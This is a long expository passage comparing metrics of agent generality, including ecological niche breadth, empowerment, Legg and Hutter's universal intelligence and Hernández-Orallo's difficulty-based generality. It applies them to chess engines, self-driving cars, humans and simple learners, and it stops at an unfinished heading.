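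Colwell and Futuyma divide the problem of categories into three parts. The first is range, or how much of an environment's variation the categories cover. The second is spacing, or how evenly they cover it. The third is that equal steps on a physical scale may not matter equally to the organism. In their example, a researcher uses plots between a stream bank and a dry hillside to count how many kinds of soil each species of mite can live in. If most of the plots are near the two ends, the species there will look broader than the ones in the middle.

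These problems all apply to self-driving systems. Waymo's system is designed for rain but not for snow or ice, so it would look adaptable on a list of ten intensities of rain and one of snow, and very specialised on a list of one kind of rain and ten kinds of snow and ice. A change of a few degrees in temperature matters little to a car in summer but a great deal when the road is about to freeze.

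#### Weighting categories by how distinct they are

Colwell and Futuyma propose using other species to find out which categories really differ. Two plots are probably much alike if the other species in the area occur in the same proportions in both, but if each plot has its own species, the plots probably differ in ways that matter to organisms. Categories that are more distinct by this test get more weight.

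Their invented example has ten species and twelve categories. Five of the species live almost entirely in the first four categories, and each of them keeps mainly to one. The other eight categories have very similar inhabitants, so the first four get 69% of the weight. Two of the remaining species each use eight categories equally, so they have the same breadth without the weights. With the weights, the one that uses all of the first four categories scores 0.931, and the one that uses only the other eight scores 0.490.

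This would make the seven chess openings count as little more than one task, because nearly every agent that plays well from one opening plays well from the others. Driving and conversation would get more weight, because some agents can do one and not the other. This would work better than simply reducing the weights in Goertzel's formula, because Colwell and Futuyma's method treats a category with a low weight as a small piece of the environment. The engine's breadth then depends on how much of the environment chess occupies.

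The result now depends on which other agents we include. If they are all humans, the weights will reflect how humans differ. Psychologists also used these differences to derive the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. If the agents include hundreds of programs that each know one opening, the openings will look very distinct. Colwell and Futuyma leave the species they are measuring out of the calculation to avoid circularity. For a comparison of humans with machines, the fairest group would probably include many kinds of animal and software, but someone would still have to decide how many of each.

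Colwell and Futuyma call their method a "fine adjustment" that can't make up for a poor research design. They say it is still impossible to compare the diets of koalas and opossums, which have more in common than a chess engine and a self-driving car do.

#### Use and ability

Niche breadth also differs from coverage because it usually describes what an organism does, which can be much narrower than what it could do. Colwell and Futuyma distinguish the "actual" niche, which researchers observe in nature, from the "virtual" niche, which the species would occupy without competitors. To measure the virtual niche, researchers may have to remove competitors or provide a large surplus of food.

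The distinction is useful for both people and machines. A professional player who spends nearly all her working hours on chess has a narrow actual niche at work, but she can still cook and drive. When Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, its cars' actual niche shrank immediately, while the software's abilities stayed about the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is about what systems can do, so records of what they usually do are weak evidence for it.

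Availability can mislead in a similar way. If nine tenths of the insects in a valley are ants, an animal whose diet is nine tenths ants may just be eating whatever it finds. Krebs describes a correction by the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, which divides each squared share by the share of that resource in the environment, $a_j$:

$$L'=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2/a_j}$$

Suppose beetles make up the other tenth of both the insects and the diet. The animal gets 1, the highest possible value, so it counts as a complete generalist. Levins's original index gives it 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 2, which is much closer to a specialist's score.

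When we apply the correction to machines, the choice of environment matters. Every task on a chess server is a chess position, and Stockfish handles them all. Relative to what is available there, the engine is a perfect generalist, like the koala among its eucalyptus leaves. It looks narrow only if we include environments where it never runs. Humans count as broader only if the comparison covers a wider world than the chess server, though that world need not be specifically human.

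### Counting the effects of actions

We could count how many different things an agent can make happen instead of listing tasks. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the amount of information an agent can send through the world from its actions to its own later perceptions. The idea came partly from the board game Othello, where players do better on average when they have more moves available.

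The calculation works like this. The agent chooses a sequence of actions $A$, and then its sensors give a reading $S$. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions on average. Empowerment is the largest value the agent could achieve by changing how often it chooses each sequence:

$$E=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S)$$

If the agent's actions have no effect on what it perceives, empowerment is 0. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of results the agent can tell apart, so two actions with the same perceived result count as one.

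Empowerment can be calculated exactly in chess. At the start of a game, each of White's eight pawns can move one or two squares and each of the two knights has two moves, which makes 20 legal moves. Each leads to a different position, so an engine that receives the new position has an empowerment of $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, for one move. The maximum number of legal moves is 218, which gives 7.8 bits. The chess composer Nenad Petrović published a position with 218 legal moves in 1964, and the article *Why a reachable position can have at most 218 playable moves* describes a computer proof that no position reachable in a game has more. When a player has only one legal move, empowerment is 0.

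Empowerment makes no reference to human tasks, but it also ignores skill. A program that picks legal moves at random has the same empowerment as Stockfish at the start of the game, 4.3 bits. Klyubin and colleagues say that empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. That may be acceptable in a measure of narrowness, since breadth and capability are different properties. But a random mover can't reliably reach any goal except moving legally, so empowerment measures something more basic than the range of tasks a system can do.

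#### Which results count as different

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty using the example of a person who can turn a page with either her left hand or her right. The two actions have the same result if we look only at which page is open afterwards, but different results if we include what she sees and feels while turning it. They settle this by counting only what the agent itself perceives. In another of their examples, a neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

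By this rule, an engine's empowerment depends on what the display program sends back. If the engine analyses a single position, prints a move and receives nothing more, its empowerment is 0. If it then receives the new position, its empowerment is up to 7.8 bits per move. The engine may also warm the processor and start a fan, but these effects don't count because it can't sense them.

For a car, the result depends on how finely we divide its perceptions. At a crossroads, for example, it might be able to follow any of 1,000 paths that its sensors can distinguish.

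| Situation | What counts as a result | Number of results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a crossroads | Which of three streets it enters | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Chess engine at the start of a game | Position on the board | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| Chess engine in Petrović's position | Position on the board | 218 | 7.8 bits |
| Car at a crossroads | Exact path | 1,000 | 10.0 bits |

The car ranks below the engine if we count streets and above it if we count exact paths. Under Klyubin and colleagues' rule, we count exact paths, because the car's sensors can distinguish them. But most of those paths are equivalent for a passenger who wants to get to the station. A list of goals would let us count equivalent paths as one, and empowerment is deliberately defined without such a list.

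Empowerment also changes with the agent's sensors, possible actions and location. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that could take four steps on a grid, where a signal weakened with distance from its source. A search program looked for the sensor arrangement that gave the agent the most empowerment at each location. The best arrangement gave 4.32 bits at the source and 2.81 bits at a point 20 squares across and 20 squares up. In a second experiment, they fixed the sensor, which had 16 possible readings, and searched for the best set of moves. The agent reached 4 bits near the source and 2.81 farther away. When they allowed longer jumps, it reached 4 bits everywhere they tested, the most that a sensor with 16 readings can provide.

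Giving a whole agent a single number would therefore require a weighted average over places. Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of tasks, but it still requires a choice of environments.

How far ahead we look also matters. There are about $4.8\times10^{44}$ reachable chess positions, so an engine that senses only the current position can never have more than about 148 bits, however many moves it makes. A human's limit is much higher. If a woman can choose from 10,000 words and hear which one she said, one word gives her 13.3 bits, more than an engine can ever get from one move.

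In the first second, a fast engine might still be ahead, because it could make hundreds of moves against an equally fast opponent while she says two or three words. Over an hour, she could write a 500-word page and reread it at the end. If she could choose each word freely, that page alone would give her more than 6,600 bits, about 45 times the most that a chessboard can hold.

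## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

With a task list or empowerment, someone still has to choose the environments. Legg and Hutter try to avoid that choice in *Universal Intelligence* by including every environment a computer could simulate and using a formula to set the weight of each one.

### Agent, environment and reward

The measure treats every test as an exchange of symbols between an agent and an environment. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody explains the task in words, since most animals and programs wouldn't understand them. The agent has to work out the task from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

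In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects this and changes its guess. Chess fits the same framework, with the position as the observation, a move as the action, a reward for winning, and the opponent as part of the environment.

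Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. No environment may give a total reward above 1, which keeps the sum finite however long the test runs. The coin game could meet this condition by giving 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess and so on. An agent that always guesses that there will be one head then expects 0.5, and an agent that guesses at random expects about 0.33. Because random play gets some reward in many environments, an agent's advantage over random play, 0.17 here, is often a clearer measure.

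### Weighting environments by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as the string itself.

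The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine. This machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Each extra bit of program halves the weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments that meet the limit on rewards. The formula is essentially Hernández-Orallo's weighted average, with the environments in $E$ as the tasks and more weight given to simpler ones.

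The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a test that rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without that principle, it is hard to see why an environment should matter more because its program is short.

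### Deep Blue and a simple learner

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a very specialised agent. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight in the total score because the program that describes it is long compared with those of the simplest environments. Deep Blue only plays chess, so its reward in other environments is low, and its total score is therefore very low.

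Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. When an observation recurs, the learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit basic regularities in a huge number of environments, including many of the simplest.

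A toy example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. It uses three simple environments and chess, and measures each agent's advantage over random play.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's advantage | Engine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Simple B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Simple C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chess | 400 bits | $2^{-400}$ | 0 | About 1 |
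| **Weighted total** | | | **0.044** | **About $2^{-400}$** |

The engine's score is about $4\times10^{-121}$, a decimal point followed by 120 zeros and a 4. The true score is probably even lower, because 400 bits is only 50 characters of text, and a program for chess has to include the rules and an opponent.

A self-driving system would probably score even lower than a chess engine, although driving involves far more variety than chess. The score would be lower because a program that simulates city streets is much longer than one for chess, and program length has little to do with breadth.

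A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent is narrow. An agent that gains 0.2 in a single environment with a complexity of 3 bits, and nothing anywhere else, scores 0.025. Another agent that gets the full advantage of 1 in a thousand environments with a complexity of 20 bits each scores less than 0.001. The broader agent scores lower because its environments are more complex. Universal intelligence mixes breadth with success in simple environments, so it is an imperfect metric of narrowness.

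AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but that you wouldn't want AIXI to drive you. AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads, cars or anything else on Earth.

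### How humans might score

In the toy case, almost any person would beat the engine. Someone who gained only a millionth of a point in environment A would score more than $10^{-7}$, far above the engine's $10^{-121}$.

It is less clear whether she would beat the learner. Legg and Hutter expect people to find the patterns in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. They suggest that humans may not score that high compared with some learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle the question. The metric can therefore rate chess engines as narrow without showing that humans are general.

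*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) reports an experiment of this kind with 20 people from a university department. Each person played in seven small worlds with three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards, which the players had to discover. Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each situation, played in the same worlds. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

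The program had some advantages. Insa Cabrera tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each, whereas most of the people said they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through. The thesis also attributes the result to the weighting, because a distribution that favours simple environments almost never produces one where social skills or knowledge from earlier tasks would help. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that the simple random patterns in these worlds suit algorithms better than people.

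If people can only tie with a table-keeping program, the metric isn't biased in their favour. Its low rating of chess engines is therefore more convincing than the same rating from a list of human tasks.

### Changing the reference machine

The ranking in the toy case depends on the reference machine. Suppose we build a new machine from the old one. If the first bit of a program is 0, the new machine runs chess, and if it is 1, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of every other environment is one bit higher than before.

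| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the simple environments | 3, 4 and 5 bits | 4, 5 and 6 bits |
| Complexity of chess | 400 bits | 1 bit |
| Learner's score | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Engine's score | About $2^{-400}$ | About 0.5 |

The engine now scores about 23 times as much as the learner, although neither agent has changed.

This is possible despite the invariance theorem, under which switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines. In the toy case it is 399 bits, which multiplies the weight of chess by $2^{399}$. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors trained on data with this kind of weighting, also warns that the constants may be large because they grow exponentially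 with the length of the translating program.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a much more general result. For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a reference machine on which that policy gets almost the highest possible score. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that gives the usual rewards while the agent follows the policy, and no reward after the agent first departs from it. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. The theorem also applies to Stockfish, because it is a computer program.

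They also show how to make AIXI fail by putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

#### Proposals for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that these machines are rigged. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. This would work in the toy case, because a description of the new machine has to include the rules of chess, which take about 400 bits on the old one. Leike and Hutter's construction has the same weakness, because the description of a machine that favours Stockfish would have to include Stockfish and its entire neural network.

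Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem, since measuring a reference machine's complexity requires another reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's failed search for natural machines in 2010. Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

More recent work has not found a natural machine either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it. That would make scores comparable, but only by convention. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer, that any class of machines with desirable properties must not allow arbitrary weights. This requirement rules out some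 classes but does not select a machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a more specific condition, which is that the machine be symmetric. They allow negative rewards, so every environment has a mirror image that punishes whatever the original rewards. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. On such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores 0, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original.

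Stockfish receives positions but no rewards, so it would keep winning in a version of chess that punished wins, whereas a person would soon start losing on purpose. Stockfish therefore scores 0 on a symmetric machine, as does an agent that moves at random. A finished self-driving system would also score 0 if it no longer received rewards on the road.

Symmetry doesn't prevent the reversal, however. If we make the machine with built-in chess symmetric, chess and its mirror image take 2 bits each to describe. Stockfish scores 0, but a programmer could add a few lines that make it play to lose after a win is punished. The modified Stockfish would score almost 0.5, while the learner would still score 0.022.

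*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats symmetry as a possible desirable property, but describes such properties as elusive. Alexander and Hutter mention a more optimistic view, in which the dependence on the machine is useful because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, someone could measure "chess intelligence" by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. But this would mean giving up on a single ranking from narrow to general.

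For chess engines, I think the choice of machine matters less than we might expect from the theorem. If the simple environments take 3, 4 and 5 bits to describe, chess would have to take 4 bits or less for the engine to overtake the learner. No ordinary programming language can describe chess in anywhere near so few bits, so the machine's designer would have to build chess in. Such a machine is clearly not the most natural one, even if we don't know which is. But for two agents with similar scores, such as a person and Q-learning, the choice of machine could easily decide which ranks higher.

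### Translating environments for engines and cars

The formula assumes that every agent can exchange symbols with every environment. Stockfish only accepts chess positions, so someone has to translate.

Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with two actions, "up" and "down", that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The agent observes only the reward. One tester might send Stockfish the starting position every time and read pawn moves as "up" and knight moves as "down". If the engine returned the same move each time, it would receive no reward. Another tester might let it play both sides of a game and read White's moves as "up" and Black's as "down". The engine would then alternate between the two actions and receive almost all the available reward. Stockfish plays chess as usual in both cases, so the difference in reward comes entirely from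 how each tester translates between the environment and the engine.

The same problem arises with cars. Suppose the observations are "warm" and "cold", and the environment rewards an agent for acting when it is warm and waiting when it is cold. If the tester shows a self-driving system a green light for "warm" and a red one for "cold", the system will do well from the start. If the tester swaps the colours, the system will do badly, and it won't learn from the rewards.

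If testers used one translation for every environment, they couldn't tailor it to each one, but they would still have to choose it. They could also average over many translations and give simpler ones more weight, but the weights would again depend on a reference machine.

Humans also need an interface. Insa Cabrera showed people coloured cells to click on, and gave the Q-learning agent strings such as "101|000|010", in which each group of digits showed which characters were in a cell. The participants complained that the colours were distracting, so a plainer display might have improved their scores. But people can learn an unfamiliar code from the rewards, while a finished engine depends on a translator that happens to suit it.

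### Computable versions

No computer can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and add a ninth that produces random values. The agent's action goes onto an input tape, the program runs for up to 1,000 steps, and the reward and observation come out on an output tape. The estimate is the agent's average reward over $N$ sampled programs:

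$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a sampled program, and $\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$ is the agent's reward in one trial of that program. The formula needs no weights, because a random generator already produces short programs more often. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score 0.

Six agents were tested, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 rounds each, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest.

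| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of expected reward for each observation and action |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also updates the values of earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulation, as an approximation to AIXI |

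This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly, but the other five agents stayed in the same order. The results were similar when they used 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, or swapped the order of observation and reward. But these are all small changes to one reference machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that further machines need testing.

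They did not test humans, chess engines or self-driving systems. Stockfish's expected score would be 0 because it ignores rewards. Even without the reversed rewards, it would almost certainly not get to play chess in a sample of 10,000 random programs, since nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer.

Legg and Veness also consider more complex reference machines, such as one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Driving would take far fewer bits to describe on such a machine, so a driving system that responded to rewards could score much higher. They say that if a test uses a complex machine, the best choice would be one that resembles the real world. But this choice would favour humans and self-driving systems, which already work in that world, over agents suited to other environments.

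Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. Their test would generate random games in a game description language, a formal language for writing rules. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can work out:

$$K(\mu)=l(\mu)+\log\tau(\mu)$$

Here $l$ is the length of the game's description and $\tau$ is its running time. With base-2 logarithms, a 100-bit game that takes a million steps has a complexity of about 120 bits. A fixed opponent counts as part of the game, so chess against Deep Blue has less weight than chess against a short, simple program. Each agent has a time limit and decides when to stop practising and start the scored games.

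Schaul and colleagues did not rank any agents, and any ranking would depend on the language used to describe the games. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in one existing game language and six lines in another. An extra line of 40 characters adds 320 bits, which divides a game's weight by $2^{320}$. They also chose games partly because people enjoy and understand them, so human preferences would affect which environments the test includes.

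Even a language that favoured board games would raise Stockfish's score only a little, because Stockfish could play only the sampled games that were chess. The procedure that trained AlphaZero would score much higher, since it could produce a separate player for many of the other games.

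## Measuring generality by the difficulty of tasks

A task can be short to describe and still very hard to do. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but playing well is difficult. Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment by the length of its description, so it does not directly account for how hard it is to succeed there.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They allow this limit because every agent has finite resources and must fail most hard tasks. A mouse could be fully general by this definition, but a chess champion who can't boil an egg could not.

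Their first example has two agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. The first agent's scores are all fairly similar, while the second does very well on some tasks and fails two completely, so the second looks like the specialist. Once we know the difficulties, the second looks more general, because it solves the easy problems consistently and fails the hard ones, while the first fails one kind of problem at every level of difficulty. Using difficulty also means we don't have to decide in advance how to group the problems, a requirement that caused trouble for entropy and niche breadth.

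### Capability and spread

The method begins with a graph called an agent characteristic curve. For each level of difficulty $h$, it shows $\psi(h)$, the share of tasks at that level that the agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh$$

Each level of difficulty counts equally, however many tasks the test includes at that level. Adding a thousand easy problems, in the same mix as the existing easy ones, would raise an agent's average score but leave its curve unchanged.

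If an agent solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is 2.5, exactly half. Any other curve with the same area has a higher average, because some of the successes must lie further to the right. Spread measures this excess, and generality is the reciprocal of spread:

$$H=\frac{1}{\Psi}\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{(2H-\Psi)\,\Psi},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

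Here $H$ is the average difficulty of the solved tasks, weighted by the agent's success at each level. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level from 0 to 10 has a capability of 5 and an $H$ of 5, so its spread is $\sqrt{(10-5)\times5}=5$.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality, which runs from −1 to +1. If $q$ is the highest difficulty on the scale, we can write it as

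$$\gamma=\pm\sqrt{\left|1-\frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}\right|}$$

with the same sign as the expression between the bars. An agent that solves everything up to some level gets +1. One whose success doesn't depend on difficulty gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

The table gives results for six invented agents on tasks of difficulty 0 to 10. The chess engine solves the 1% of tasks at each level that are chess problems.

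| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to level 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves everything above level 5 and nothing below it | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |
| Person who solves 60% of the easiest tasks, falling steadily to none at level 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.86 |
| Chess engine | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
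| Beginner's chess program, which solves 1% of tasks up to level 1 and none above | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | +0.95 |

The first three agents have the same capability, so the method separates capability from generality. High generality also makes an agent predictable. A fully general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one, so we can tell from its capability alone which tasks it can solve.

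### How specialists score

The generality column is misleading for agents with very low capability. The chess engine's generality is twice the person's and five times that of the agent that solves half of everything. An agent that solves very little has a small spread, and one that solves nothing has a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality. The raw figure is only useful for comparing agents of similar capability.

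Normalised generality gives a more reasonable result for the engine, which comes out narrower than the person. The engine scores 0 because a task's difficulty doesn't help predict whether the engine can do it, while the person scores 0.86.

But the beginner's chess program gets 0.95, even though it solves only 1% of the easiest tasks. Normalised generality is high when an agent's successes are mostly among the easy tasks, even if the agent fails most of those tasks, so a weak specialist can score higher than a versatile human. The curves show the problem, since the person's starts at 60% and the program's at 1%. I would therefore always report the height of the curve at its easy end alongside the two numbers.

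Measuring generality by the difficulty of tasks removes the need to group them, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include. If every task is a chess problem, Stockfish's curve stays near 100% until the very hardest positions, and the engine looks almost fully general.

### Tests on people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of existing and new test results. The table shows the main ones. In the last column, a negative correlation would mean that the more capable agents tended to be less general.

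| Test | Agents | Source of the difficulty levels | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Properties of each maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | Computation needed | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
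| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | How many systems fell short of the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| General video games | 23 AI systems | Ranks among the systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |

In the maze test, people had to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. About 13% of them (66 people) had a normalised generality below 0, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. They may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

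Of these tests, the letter series test comes closest to a direct comparison between people and narrow programs. Test-takers continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing one. Two programs that only look for arithmetic progressions, such as a, c, e, g, had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type and missed easy series of other types. MagicHaskeller, a program that learns rules from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human group on both measures.

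Other programs always gave the same letter. Most of these had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" scored higher because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems. The same flaw helps the beginner's chess program.

In the object recognition test, the subject saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. Humans had the highest capability and generality. Humans and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the least distorted images, while every network did worse than that on some of them. However, the range of difficulties was small, and the human results combined data from 1,472 people, which smooths out gaps in individual performance.

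Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also analysed 140 trials from a test that compared people with Q-learning programs, and found that the programs were more general, although the two groups had similar capability. The trials probably came from Insa Cabrera's experiment with small worlds containing Good and Evil, since his 20 people each played in seven worlds. A metric biased towards humans would be unlikely to give this result, but the worlds were tiny and the people had found the task confusing.

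#### Chess programs against each other

For two World Computer Chess Championships, the difficulty of each game was the opponent's final score. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of notes that preceded the paper, gives the results for each program. In 2005 Zappa won all its games except a draw with Fute, which lost all its other games. The draw counted as a failure for Zappa against the weakest opponent and as a success for Fute against the strongest. Zappa and Fute, the best and worst programs in the tournament, therefore both had among the lowest raw generality values, 0.28 and 0.26 respectively.

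The bias towards weak agents appears in real data. In 2015 the weakest program, Fridolin, had a capability of only 0.62 but the highest raw generality, 2.28. The top program, Jonny, had a capability of 7.25 and a generality of 0.64.

The two accounts also differ on which tournament's players were more general. The notes give an average raw generality of 0.52 for 2005 and 0.87 for 2015. The paper gives normalised averages of 0.73 for 2005 and 0.41 for 2015, yet one of its captions describes 2015 as more general. Whichever is right, these figures only describe how consistently chess programs beat weaker chess programs.

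#### A low score or a bad scale

Average generality is high when difficulty predicts success well. A low average can therefore mean either that the agents are specialised or that the difficulty scale is wrong. In one experiment, rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 72 they had already smelled. Researchers had assumed that a rat would do well up to the limit of its memory and then fail, but for most rats, the success rate hardly depended on the number of odours. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the assumption about memory, not as evidence that rats are narrow.

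The same doubt applies to an engine's score of 0, which is low because the scale spreads chess problems evenly across all difficulty levels. Another scale might not do this, so how we measure difficulty matters as much as how we choose tasks and weights for the earlier metrics.

### Three sources of difficulty

Fortresses, the blocked positions that confused AlphaZero, show how much can depend on the difficulty scale. In a test made up entirely of chess problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, suppose an engine solves everything except fortresses, which take up half a level. A scale based on how far ahead a player must search rates fortresses as very hard, because the draw may be fifty moves away, but one based on human results could rate some of them as easy.

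| Where the scale puts fortresses | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 9.5 to 10 | 9.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Levels 2 to 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 | −0.76 |

The engine solves the same positions in both rows, but it is perfectly general within chess on the first scale and almost as specialised as possible on the second.

#### Computation

Difficulty could instead come from the amount of computation a solution needs, which doesn't refer to humans. The letter series test used a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, known as $Kt$. For a task $\mu$, it is

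$$h(\mu)=\min_{\pi}\bigl[L(\pi)+\log_2 T(\pi,\mu)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the programs that solve the task, $L$ is a program's length in bits and $T$ is the number of steps it takes. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure counts time as well as length, and here it applies to the solution rather than the environment.

A program that finds checkmates by trying every move might be 1,000 bits long. With 35 legal moves in each position, it needs about $2^5$ steps to find a mate in one and about $2^{46}$ to find a mate in five, so the difficulties are about 1,005 and 1,046. On this scale, a problem that many club players can't solve is only 4% harder than one for beginners, because doubling the search time adds only one bit. Knowledge adds much more, since every stored fact makes the program longer. A conversation about history would probably rate as harder than almost any chess problem.

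The choice of reference machine still matters, but less than it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. In the earlier example, building chess into the machine multiplied the weight of chess by $2^{399}$. On the difficulty scale, the same change would lower a chess problem by at most about 399 bits. Hernández-Orallo argues that this makes the scale more stable, although he accepts that two reference machines can still give very different curves.

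In his notes, he also uses this measure of difficulty to ask whether a collection of narrow programs could be general. There are about $2^h$ possible solutions of length $h$. Storing a separate solution for every task up to 20 bits would take about 40 million bits, and for every task up to 40 bits, about 86 trillion. A modular system can count as general by his metric, which depends only on results, but adding one skill at a time quickly becomes impractical.

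Of the three sources, this one best avoids human standards, and it predicted human performance well. The 48 people had a mean normalised generality of 0.45, so they mostly solved the series that need little computation and missed the ones that need a lot. The scale was not based on human results, but the people still scored higher for generality than most of the specialised programs.

But $Kt$ is practical only for very simple tasks. The letter series came from a generator designed to make their difficulty known. Nobody can find the shortest or fastest program that drives across San Francisco, so we can't use $Kt$ to place driving and chess on the same scale.

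#### Properties of the problem

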